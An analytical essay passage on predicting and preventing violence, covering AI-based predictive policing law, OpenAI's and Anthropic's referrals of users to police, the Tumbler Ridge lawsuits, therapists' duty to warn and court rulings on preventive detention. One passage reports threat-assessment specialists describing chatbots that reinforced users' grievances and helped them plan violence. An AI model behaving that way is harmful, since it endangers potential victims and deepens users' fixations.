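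The article makes an exception that lets police use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. An officer who has found bomb-making materials in a man's garage could use software to help determine whether he belongs to a group planning an attack. She could not start by having the software score people by age and address, then visit those with the highest scores.

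The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions in the same month, though they do not bind the courts. One of their examples of a banned system predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places. Systems that assess a person's risk of offending on more than profiling are usually lawful, but the Act classes them as high-risk and imposes duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its own police can be fined.

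The Act does not apply in Florida or Illinois, but their programmes are a useful test of its wording. Marking a child as a future offender because of a D grade and a few absences is close to what the legislators wanted to stop. Yet the Pasco system, which one of the residents' lawyers called "a glorified Excel spreadsheet", may not count as AI under the Act, which excludes software that only applies rules written by people. The article also covers only predictions of who will offend, so it may not cover Chicago's first model, which predicted who would be murdered.

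The word "solely" may matter most. If officers add or remove a few names from a list, as Chicago's police headquarters did, a force could argue that the result does not rest solely on profiling. That argument would be weak if the officers had no facts about a crime and merely approved the scores.

In the angry man's case, the ban would cover a forecast on Monday based only on his age, his temper and the end of his relationship. His message to a friend that he could kill her is a verifiable fact, which an officer could read and judge for herself. Its link to a criminal activity is less clear, since he may only have been venting. Once he has bought the gun on Thursday, an officer who considers the purchase and the message together has a much better case for using the exception.

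### Bias in the records

Critics of these programmes often combine three objections: the forecasts were wrong, they repeated biases in police records, and the visits were themselves a punishment. These objections call for different remedies. Better forecasts would answer the first but not necessarily the second, because a model can predict arrests very accurately and still reflect the habits of the officers who made them.

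Chicago's list shows how this could happen. About 77 per cent of the people on it were African American, in a city where roughly a third of residents are. But the share was almost the same among the 17,754 people from whom Saunders and colleagues drew their comparison group, so the model did little to widen the gap among people already linked to a murder victim. People could have such a link, though, only if the police had arrested them together with somebody else. Two young men who smoked cannabis on a heavily patrolled corner were probably more likely to acquire a link than two who smoked in a college dormitory.

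Biased policing does not explain the whole gap, because rates of violence also differ between racial groups. Statewatch quotes Home Office figures showing that, in the year to March 2018, Black people in England and Wales were 4.7 times as likely as white people to be victims of homicide. Uneven patrols can hardly explain that difference, since the police record nearly every homicide wherever it happens. Black people were also 8.0 times as likely to be suspects. Biased suspicion may explain some of the difference between the two figures, but so may killings in which several people attack one victim.

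A model can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Statewatch cites the Ministry of Justice's own research, which found that the scores probation officers use worked less well for Black offenders than for white ones. If a model is worse at ranking one group, then at any given threshold more of its members will be wrongly flagged, or the police will miss more of the dangerous people among them.

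Arrests that follow from a score can also raise later scores, as the 16 arrests of Jones's son might have done. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, describe how a person once labelled risky may keep meeting systems that treat the label as new evidence of risk. They propose giving records less weight as they age and letting people have such inferences reassessed. A police force could also train its models to predict outcomes that depend less on officers' choices, such as hospital admissions for gunshot wounds. The outcome data would then be more trustworthy, though the models' inputs might still come from arrests.

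### Visits that help and visits that punish

The police have a reasonable argument for visiting people early, because a conversation is a minor intrusion and a murder is irreversible. Saunders and colleagues cite the view that wrongly flagging a harmless person is likely to do less harm than missing a dangerous one. They add that false positives matter less if the response is cheap and harmless, but can become "a huge problem" if it is invasive.

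Some early contact does seem to work. In focused deterrence, police officers and community workers meet a small group of people involved in violence, warn them that further violence will bring a swift response, and offer them help. A review summarised by Saunders and colleagues found such programmes promising for reducing crime. But the people running them chose participants using local knowledge rather than a statistical model, and most of the studies measured crime in the area, not what happened to the people contacted.

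In one Chicago district, the police commander or her deputy visited people on the list, or their families, with someone from a charity that coordinated services for former offenders. They warned that the listed person was at risk of being murdered, a response that at least matched what the list predicted. The visits reached fewer than 5 per cent of the people on the list, and the researchers could not find out whether any of those visited received help, so the evaluation provides almost no evidence on whether a supportive use of the list would have saved lives.

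British officials are now making plans of both kinds. In January 2026 Sir Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, proposed using predictive tools to find the 1,000 men most dangerous to women and girls in England and Wales. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* quotes him as wanting to "take the battle to those individuals". He had a serious reason, since such men often move from one victim to the next and are hard to convict. According to the official record, *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, a risk tool used by two police forces in southern England is also intended for the more modest purpose of testing which responses to domestic abusers reduce harm.

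The following month the Ministry of Justice announced a system to identify children at risk of becoming offenders, so that schools, doctors, social workers and the police could support them sooner. Key4biz's *UK, l'AI per prevedere e prevenire la criminalità minorile* reports that 33 per cent of children who have spent time in care receive a caution before they turn 18, compared with 4 per cent of those who have never been in care. If the ministry flagged every child who had been in care, about two thirds of them would reach 18 without a caution. That might be acceptable if flagged children got a tutor or a place at a youth club. But Pasco County also described its programme as support, so the ministry will need to show what flagged children receive and whether the police can use the flag for anything else.

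Whether a visit is help or a penalty depends a good deal on whether the person can end it. Suppose an officer knocks on the angry man's door on Wednesday, tells him the police know about his message, gives him a counsellor's number and leaves when he asks. If the forecast was wrong, he has lost ten minutes and no longer believes his messages are private. If deputies instead come back every few days for a year and fine him for the state of his lawn, he could lose his home because of a wrong forecast.

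## When do AI companies report users who may become violent?

The police in Chicago and Pasco County built their lists largely from arrest records. AI companies have different evidence, because some people tell a chatbot that they want to kill someone. A company cannot search a house or arrest anybody, so apart from closing the person's account, the most it can do is tell the police. Its referral threshold is the level of assessed risk at which it tells them.

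### From a flagged message to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how a conversation with ChatGPT can end in a call to the police. There are five main steps:

1. Automated flag. Software scans what users write and how they behave for signs that they are breaking the company's rules or planning harm.
2. Human review. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag or pass the case on.
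3. Risk assessment. In a small share of cases, staff investigate further and rate the danger against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. Ban. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI closes the account, closes any others the person has and tries to stop them opening new ones. Users can appeal.
5. Referral to the police. OpenAI does this when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

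OpenAI bans users for how they have used ChatGPT, but whether it refers them to the police depends on what they may do next. The company says that most bans for violence do not lead to a referral. People make both decisions, so the AI does not contact the police on its own initiative.

Suppose the angry man had sent his Monday message to ChatGPT instead of to a friend. A reviewer would see a possible victim but no plan, weapon or date, and might well dismiss the flag. If he mentioned on Thursday that he had bought a handgun, the reviewer would have much more reason to pass the case on.

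### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user who had been describing scenes of gun violence. Mother Jones reports that employees debated whether to tell the police, and that the company's leaders decided the user did not pose a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

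The families' lawyers say that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled them. OpenAI denies this.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that the attack could have been prevented. He may be right. A report from OpenAI would have reached the local police more than seven months before the attack, though it might have led only to one visit. The best argument for reporting Van Rootselaar is that the police already knew about other worrying behaviour by her and OpenAI knew what she was writing, but nobody knew both.

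### What "imminent" means when nobody names a date

On 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canadian ministers about the case. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, she told them that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago". The new criteria allow for users who may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. O'Leary added that OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account now.

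Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the criteria had changed, but OpenAI had not answered when the article appeared. If they changed "several months" before late February, the change came before the shooting, and OpenAI apparently did not apply the new criteria to people it had already banned.

It is also unclear how strict the old test was. Mother Jones quotes it as "credible and imminent", but Global News quotes the company as having found no "credible or imminent planning". Under the second version, but not the first, staff would report a credible plan for an attack next year.

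Both the old and the new criteria use the word "imminent", but the new ones seem not to use it in the ordinary sense. In the law of self-defence, an attack more than seven months away is not imminent. OpenAI could reply that its reviewers would not have known the date in June 2025, and that an attack with no stated date might come tomorrow. But that is true of almost anyone who writes seriously about hurting people. If an attack with no known date counts as imminent, the word excludes only users who say they will wait, and the decision depends on whether the threat is credible. Bethlehem's proposal for the law of war broadened the word's meaning in a similar way.

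A loose test of imminence is much easier to defend for reporting someone than for using force against them, because a report injures nobody by itself, and an officer who receives one must still meet the legal requirements for a search or an arrest. But police who see the word "imminent" in a referral may respond as if it had its usual meaning. OpenAI would be clearer if it dropped the word and said how likely an attack must seem, and over what period, before it calls the police.

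### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

In the summer of 2025, staff from several OpenAI departments met to go through about ten cases and settle when the company should contact the police, according to Mint's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, while its legal team wanted to give users more privacy and warned that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person and their family.

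Two of the cases involved teenagers. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. It decided not to report a boy in Texas who had acted out a school shooting with ChatGPT in long sessions and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun. As far as the employees know, the boy has not hurt anyone. That does not prove the decision was right, since he may have been dangerous and later changed his mind.

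In October 2026 OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals between July and September. At that rate it would make more than 800 a year, 27 to 53 times the earlier figure, which came from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper. The looser criteria probably explain much of the increase, but OpenAI may also have had more users, better detection or a different way of counting. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter.

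Neither number measures how many of the people reported were dangerous. Because serious attacks are so rare, many of those people probably were not. The numbers also leave out dangerous users the company failed to report, as happened at Tumbler Ridge. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know what the police found after each referral, and how many people who later committed attacks had worried a reviewer but were not reported.

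OpenAI plans to publish its first community safety report in early 2027. Its current transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026 and 126,597 reports about child exploitation. It does not include the number of violent users the company reported on its own initiative.

### What happened to people who threatened violence to Claude

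Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has been less specific about its threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* quotes its privacy policy, which allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The policy lets Anthropic go to the police without specifying when it will, and it does not require the harm to be imminent. The company's report on government requests does not include referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

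At least five conversations with Claude reached the police between August and December 2026:

| Place | Date of messages | Reported target | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, Texas | 11 August | An elementary school | Police arrested a 22-year-old man on a felony charge |
| San Francisco | 14 August | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | No arrest or charge |
| Lee County, Florida | 26 September | The sheriff's office | Deputies arrested a woman on a felony charge |
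| Katzrin, Israel | 12 November | The user's wife | Police seized his handgun, and prosecutors indicted him for making threats |
| Namyangju, South Korea | 24 November | Anthropic's headquarters | Police searched his home and found nothing dangerous |

The table lists cases that reached the press. A referral that led to a short phone call, or to nothing, would rarely become news, so the table cannot show what share of referrals are justified.

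The Israeli case most resembles that of the angry man. Gulf News' *Israeli man indicted after Claude's safety systems flag threats during divorce proceedings* reports that a 41-year-old man was angry about the financial terms of his divorce. According to the indictment, he told Claude that he would kill his wife if the court ruled against him, and mentioned that he legally owned a handgun. Anthropic's systems flagged the conversation as an emergency, and the information reached the Israeli police through international channels. His wife told investigators that he had also threatened her, and the indictment says he had earlier raised his fist at her in her bedroom.

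The police therefore had evidence from someone who knew him, as well as the chat. Taking his gun was a fairly mild form of preventive restraint, which removed the most obvious means of killing her. The prosecution is different because both charges are for making threats, so the prosecutors do not have to prove that he would have carried them out.

The same is true in Florida, where a written threat of a mass shooting is a felony. A conviction under such a law would show that someone made a threat, but not that the forecast of an attack was correct. OpenAI's referrals lead to similar charges. In March the company told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had written to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation, but nobody knows whether he would have attacked her.

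People usually make threats to frighten somebody, so it is odd to call a message to a chatbot a threat. The Florida woman said that the conversation was a "diary". But the state's law covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", which could include a reviewer at Anthropic. If the courts accept that reading, her words may be a crime only because the company checks what its users write.

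A false alarm can bring police to a person's home, as it did in South Korea. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI* reports that Anthropic sent a man's messages to the FBI, which contacted the police in Seoul. Officers traced him through his internet address and went to his flat with a tactical unit on standby. He said that Claude's answers had frustrated him and that he had been joking. The police saw no immediate danger and did not book him, though they were still considering charges. They had arrived eight days after he wrote the messages. That would have been too late to stop an imminent attack, and if no attack was imminent, they had time to find out more about him before going to his flat.

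Two of the five reported targets were Anthropic's headquarters and its chief executive, and neither case had led to a charge by early December. A company that is the target of a threat is not well placed to judge calmly whether it is credible, though any business would call the police about a threat to its staff. Anthropic has not explained what criteria it applied in the South Korean case.

### The duty of therapists

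American law already imposes a duty on therapists whose patients confide violent plans. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, when she came back from a summer in Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did, but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her about two months later.

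Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. Depending on the case, they may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. Although the psychologist had told the police, the court allowed the parents to pursue their claim that somebody should have warned their daughter.

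The duty can apply even when an attack is not imminent. When Poddar confided in the psychologist, the woman he later killed was thousands of miles away and would not be back for weeks. A warning uses no force against the patient, so there is less reason to wait until an attack is imminent.

William Clark, one of the dissenting judges, thought the duty would cause more violence than it prevented, because patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts. The court later limited the duty in a 1980 case about a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him without warning the neighbours, and he killed a boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any identifiable person.

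### British Columbia's lawsuit

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. They want the company to pay for the emergency response, trauma care, a replacement school and other public costs. In the first of their eight claims, they ask the court to extend the Tarasoff duty to an AI company, which no court has yet done (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

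The comparison with therapists works in some ways, since OpenAI's staff read what Van Rootselaar had written and took it seriously enough to ban her. But a therapist has professional training and usually meets the patient, whereas a reviewer has only the text and may never learn who wrote it or whether it is fiction. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the company's argument that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI's lawyers also say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that starting in November 2025 the account's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three.

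The argument about the school could be strong, given the 1980 ruling on identifiable victims. However, OpenAI's own criteria don't require a user to name a target. The two positions are consistent, because a company may choose to report more people than the law requires, but the families can fairly ask why a danger that is now clear enough for OpenAI to call the police would not have been clear enough to create a legal duty.

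The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and report threats, and then did so carelessly. This claim doesn't depend on comparing OpenAI to a therapist. If it succeeds, other companies will have a reason to promise less. Similarly, a company could escape a duty based on what its reviewers actually conclude by employing no reviewers. A legal requirement that applied to every company would avoid both problems. This is why Eby has asked for a national minimum threshold, saying that the companies "cannot be trusted" to set their own.

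In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing in part that the American constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech. It also wants the cases moved to British Columbia, a request that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear on 17 December. On 3 December she ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, with narrow redactions for matters such as tactical advice, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). As of early December, no court had decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

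### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, deals with chatbots separately from social media. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The same rule would apply to suicide and self-harm.

The bill would require each chatbot company to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police or another police force. It would not require companies to notify the police, and a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The plan would also have to state how many notifications the company made, to which forces and in what circumstances. It would not have to include what the police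 found, unless later regulations require it, so Canadians might learn how many people a company had reported but not how many of those reports were false alarms.

The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that the Commission would also issue guidelines on when companies should notify the police. These could become something like the national threshold that Eby wants. The bill refers to "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury, with no mention of imminence. If the Commission adopted that wording, companies would have to consider reporting people on much weaker evidence than OpenAI's published test requires.

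The bill is not yet law. It passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 29 October and went to a committee, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*. On 5 December, howardalaw (2026) wrote in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Both the House and the Senate must then approve the bill.

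In the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson, of a Canadian civil liberties group campaigning against the bill, argues that a chatbot can interrupt dangerous conversations only if the company monitors all of them. Such monitoring would be less of a change than he suggests, because OpenAI already scans conversations for signs of violence. A chatbot also has to process a message to answer it, so it could direct a user to a crisis line without any employee reading the message.

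Neilson's argument about incentives is stronger. He expects companies that face fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue to report doubtful cases to the police. The lawsuits give companies the same incentive. A company that fails to report an attacker may face dozens of claims and years of bad publicity, whereas a false alarm mostly harms the person whom the police visit.

### Missed attacks, false alarms and candid conversation

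The threshold for reporting a user should depend both on how much worse an attack is than a needless police visit and on how many harmless people a company would report for each attack that the police prevent. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, and no police visit to a harmless person is nearly as bad as that, which favours a low threshold. But reports prevent attacks only if the police can do something useful with them, and campus officers had Poddar in custody and let him go.

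As with the visits in Chicago, false alarms matter less if the police respond mildly. Saving one life might justify hundreds of unnecessary telephone calls, but perhaps not hundreds of unnecessary searches by armed officers. AI companies do not control how the police respond, but they can send the whole context and say plainly how uncertain they are, so that officers do not treat every referral as an emergency.

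Users lose privacy when OpenAI's staff read their conversations, whether or not the company then calls the police. For each user OpenAI reports, its staff presumably read the conversations of many others who turn out to be novelists, worried parents or people in a bad mood. A lower threshold for calling the police does not add to that intrusion if reviewers read the same conversations as before, but it does make the consequences of a misreading worse. Users may also have less legal protection than they assume, since Judge Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the American law protecting electronic communications applies to ChatGPT.

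Clark's objection to the Tarasoff duty applies to chatbots too. If the angry man knows that ChatGPT may report him, he may keep his thoughts to himself on Monday, and the company will lose its evidence and its chance to calm him down. A careful plotter could switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where no reviewer would see his messages. Referrals would then mostly catch people who are impulsive or unaware of the rules, though many killers are impulsive. There seems to be no good evidence yet on how many users have become less candid.

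Candour also does less good if the chatbot makes matters worse. A good therapist challenges a violent patient, but threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones about chatbots that had reinforced people's grievances and helped them plan. One of them, Andrea Ringrose, called this "facilitated fixation". Another cautioned that such cases do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives. If a chatbot does encourage a user, though, the first remedy is to change its answers, which the company can do without reporting the user to anyone.

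OpenAI has begun using milder measures. Since July 2026, when it closes a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, it has alerted any parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user seems fixated on hurting someone. Ending a conversation stops the chatbot from reinforcing the fixation, but it also cuts off a person who may have nobody else to talk to. A ban has the same drawback, and Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after being banned.

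On Monday, ChatGPT could reasonably try to calm the angry man and give him the number of a crisis line. If he wrote on Thursday that he had bought a gun and still meant to kill his former partner, OpenAI should call the police, even though the attack would be two days away. The call would give her those two days to get away, though he would lose some privacy.

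## Does restraint before any act punish a person for intentions?

If OpenAI calls the police about the angry man on Thursday, the police will have to decide what to do with someone who has bought a gun legally and hurt nobody. Holding him until Sunday might save his former partner's life, but a common objection is that it would punish him for his intentions. That is true only if his intention is the sole ground for holding him and holding him counts as punishment. Both are open to doubt, because by Thursday he has acted on his plan, and states lock people up in several ways that they do not call punishment.

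### From thought to attempt

The man's violent thought on Monday and his settled intention by Wednesday are not crimes by themselves. His preparation on Thursday is usually not a crime either, although legislatures have made exceptions, such as owning burglars' tools in order to use them. Ferzan argues in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011) that states have stretched the criminal law to cover more and more early conduct, much of which deserves little or no punishment, because they want to lock up dangerous people.

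An attempt requires both an intention and an act. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Criminal attempt* (2023) uses the Model Penal Code's "substantial step" test, which is easier to meet than the common law test. The treatise section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the test is easier to meet because someone who acts on a criminal purpose is dangerous enough to stop even if he is not yet close to succeeding.

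The Code's examples of a substantial step include lying in wait, following the intended victim and scouting the place where the crime is planned. Buying a handgun is weaker evidence of a criminal purpose, because most people who buy one never shoot anybody. A jury that had read the man's messages might still think the purchase was enough. A prosecutor would have a much better case once he was driving to her house on Saturday with the gun in the car.

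Pennsylvania also gives a defence to someone who voluntarily and completely gives up his plan before the crime takes place. The man can use this defence if he turns the car round because he is ashamed, but not if he does so because he has seen a police car outside her house.

A person can commit two other crimes before reaching the stage of an attempt. One is conspiracy, an agreement between people to commit a crime. If the man's brother agreed on Wednesday to drive him to the house, both could be guilty by Thursday, though many places also require that one of them take some small step, such as filling the tank. Agreeing is an act, and it makes a plan harder to drop because each of them now expects the other to go through with it.

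The other is making a threat. If the man had sent his Monday message to his former partner instead of to a friend, he might have committed a crime that day. For a conviction, American constitutional law requires that he at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would take his words as a threat of violence. He could therefore be guilty even if he was bluffing, but a man who chose the date of a murder and told no one would not yet have committed a crime.

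### Why intentions are not crimes

One reason not to punish intentions is that they are hard to prove, since angry people often say things they do not mean. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, thought that if the law punished wicked intentions, everybody would be a criminal.

People also change their minds. If the man were already guilty of a serious crime on Wednesday, he would have less reason to return the gun on Friday. The defence for people who abandon an attempt similarly rewards them for stopping.

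The third reason is that thought deserves protection for its own sake. People need to be able to imagine terrible things, and even to want them for a while, without answering to the state. A government that punished intentions would have to look for them in diaries, private messages and conversations with friends.

An AI that reads people's messages and predicts attacks accurately may reduce doubts about whether an intention can be proved and whether the person will change their mind. But it makes the argument from freedom of thought more pressing, because searching everybody's private words for bad intentions used to be impossible and is now fairly easy.

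These reasons not to punish people for intentions do not all apply equally to restraint, so the difference between the two matters a good deal. Keeping a man away from one house for a weekend, for example, does not reduce his reasons to change his mind, and it may even give him time to do so.

### Four ways to tell prevention from punishment

Punishment responds to a wrong somebody has committed. It expresses blame and is meant to be unpleasant, and its length should depend on how serious the wrong was. Punishing the man on Wednesday for Saturday's murder, which philosophers call prepunishment, would be justified only if he already deserved it. Prevention, which responds to a future harm, need not involve blame, should be no harsher than safety requires, and should end when the danger does.

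The four things to check are therefore purpose, censure, conditions and duration. Purpose is the easiest to fake, because a legislature can call almost anything prevention. Even an honestly stated purpose is a poor guide, since one reason to imprison a murderer is to stop him from killing again.

Censure is difficult to remove from preventive restraint. Nathan (2020) discusses court orders that restrict people's actions to prevent future harm, and accepts the claim that these orders are punitive. People subject to such an order can expect their neighbours to condemn them. If a judge orders the angry man to keep off his former partner's street, his neighbours will probably conclude that he is violent, whatever the judge says about blame. This stigma could be called a side effect, as it is for someone whose neighbours avoid him because he has tuberculosis, but that is less convincing when officials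 know the stigma will follow and do nothing to limit it.

Conditions and duration are easier for an outsider to check. They became important in three well-known cases.

### *Salerno*: detention before trial

Prosecutors said Anthony Salerno was the boss of the Genovese crime family in New York. In 1986 they charged him and Vincent Cafaro with racketeering that included conspiracy to murder, and asked a judge to hold both men until trial, arguing that they were dangerous. A 1984 law allowed this for serious charges if no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people.

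In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which lets judges detain dangerous defendants before trial. The majority called this detention "regulatory" rather than punitive, because Congress meant it to prevent danger and it was not excessive for that purpose. Defendants got a prompt hearing with a lawyer, and the government had to prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence. The jail had to keep them apart from convicts where practicable, and other laws limited how long they could wait for trial. The majority did not say how long a person could be detained before regulation became punishment.

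Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, showed how little this test ruled out. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, much of it at night, and imposing a dusk-to-dawn curfew on everyone without a job. Because the aim would be to prevent crime, the curfew would not be punishment by the majority's reasoning. The majority could reply that the curfew would be excessive. But Marshall was right that people can have a strong complaint against a restriction even if it does not punish them.

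He also pointed out that Cafaro was no longer in jail. Cafaro had agreed to work secretly for the government, which had then consented to his release on bail. Perhaps Cafaro had become less dangerous, or perhaps officials tolerate more danger from people who are useful to them.

*Salerno* would not allow the police to hold the angry man on Wednesday, because the government must first show probable cause that the defendant committed the crime it has charged him with. If the police arrested him on Saturday for attempted murder, a judge could use a forecast to help decide whether to release him before trial.

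### *Hendricks*: detention after a sentence

Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children repeatedly since 1955. In 1994, when he had served nearly ten years for his latest offences, Kansas asked a court to confine him under a new law on sexually violent predators. He testified that he could not control the urge when he was under stress, and that only his death would be sure to stop him. A jury found beyond a reasonable doubt that he was a sexually violent predator as the law defined it.

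In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), Hendricks argued that Kansas was punishing him twice, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Kansas used his past crimes only as evidence of his condition and could commit people whom no court had convicted. It also reasoned that the threat of confinement could hardly deter people who lacked control over their behaviour. Kansas said that it kept people committed this way in much the same conditions as other committed patients. Each commitment order lasted at most a year, after which the state had to prove its case again.

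The majority also said that dangerousness alone ordinarily does not justify indefinite confinement. The state had to prove that Hendricks also had a mental abnormality that made it difficult or impossible for him to control himself. Prison Legal News' *Kansas Sexual Predator Civil Commitment Standards Refined by U.S. Supreme Court* describes the later case of Michael Crane, in which the Kansas courts required proof that he could not control himself at all. The justices held in 2002 that proof of serious difficulty controlling himself was enough.

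Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *Hendricks* focused on treatment. Kansas conceded that Hendricks's condition was treatable, but the law delayed his treatment until his prison term was over. Breyer thought a state mainly interested in making him less dangerous would have started treating him earlier. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but warned that the law's practical effect might be confinement for life. He also said a state must not use civil confinement to make up for a plea bargain it regretted.

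The angry man has no known mental disorder, and jealousy is not one. A man who chooses a day, buys a gun and waits until Saturday has considerable self-control. That may make him more dangerous, but it also means the reasoning in *Hendricks* does not apply to him.

### *M. v. Germany*: a different answer

A German court convicted a man known as M. of attempted murder and robbery in 1986. It sentenced him to five years in prison followed by preventive detention, which at the time could last at most ten years. In 1998 Germany abolished the ten-year limit, even for people already in detention. When M.'s ten years ended in 2001, the courts kept him locked up because they thought he would commit further violent crimes. Germany's constitutional court upheld the decision because it considered preventive detention not to be a penalty, so the ban on increasing a penalty after the crime did not apply.

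In its *Case of M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that M.'s preventive detention was a penalty, whatever German law called it, and that Germany had unlawfully extended it. M. lived in a separate wing of an ordinary prison. He could wear his own clothes, had more pocket money and could furnish his cell, but the judges saw no substantial difference from serving a sentence. They also found that Germany offered such detainees little extra help to become less dangerous. By the time of the ruling, M. had spent more than three times as long in preventive detention as his prison sentence had lasted.

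The American and European judges differed partly in how far they trusted the state. In *Hendricks*, the majority accepted the civil label unless Hendricks produced "the clearest proof" that the law was punitive. The European judges gave more weight to the conditions and length of the detention. Their method is better for anyone worried about disguised punishment, because officials choose the label.

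It also gives a state a reason to improve the conditions. Germany later moved people like M. to separate centres with more therapy. In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the same court found no violation when Germany detained a man of "unsound mind" under the new system.

The European Convention on Human Rights allows detention to prevent "an offence", but the European Court of Human Rights requires that offence to be concrete and specific, particularly as to its place, time and victims. Germany could not rely on this provision in *M. v. Germany* because nobody could say where or when M. would attack, or whom. The AI's forecast for the angry man includes all three details.

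Even a specific forecast does not permit a long detention. In a 2018 case about Danish football supporters, the court accepted that police may hold somebody briefly to stop a specific offence, even if they do not plan to prosecute him. It meant hours rather than days. Police who relied on that ruling could perhaps hold the man on Saturday evening, but not from Wednesday to Sunday. He could also make another plan once they released him.

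### The quarantine analogy

Quarantine is the clearest example of confinement without punishment, because people in quarantine have usually done nothing wrong and no one thinks they have. The U.S. Supreme Court used this example in *Hendricks*, observing that a state's confinement of people who have an untreatable, highly contagious disease is not punishment.

Some philosophers would model the whole criminal justice system on quarantine. *Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gregg Caruso, explains that he rejects the idea that offenders deserve to suffer. He would separate dangerous people from others under the right of self-defence, much as health officials separate people who are infectious. If danger alone justifies separation, it is hard to explain why the state should wait for a crime before separating anyone.

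The analogy also offers some support for detaining the angry man on a weak forecast. Health officials quarantine everyone exposed to a disease, though most may turn out to be healthy. People accept this when the confinement is short and comfortable and the disease is deadly. Many people would also think it justified to hold ten men for a weekend in a decent hotel, with a guard at the door, if one of them would otherwise have killed somebody.

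However, an infected person is dangerous whatever he decides, while the angry man is dangerous only if he decides to attack, and someone can try to talk him out of it. Most infections also end after a fairly predictable time, and a laboratory test can often show that the patient is no longer infectious. No comparable test would show that the angry man had given up his plan. Finally, people will not think a patient is a murderer because he was quarantined for measles. The analogy therefore works best for confinement that is brief, comfortable and private, and gives little support to years in a prison wing.

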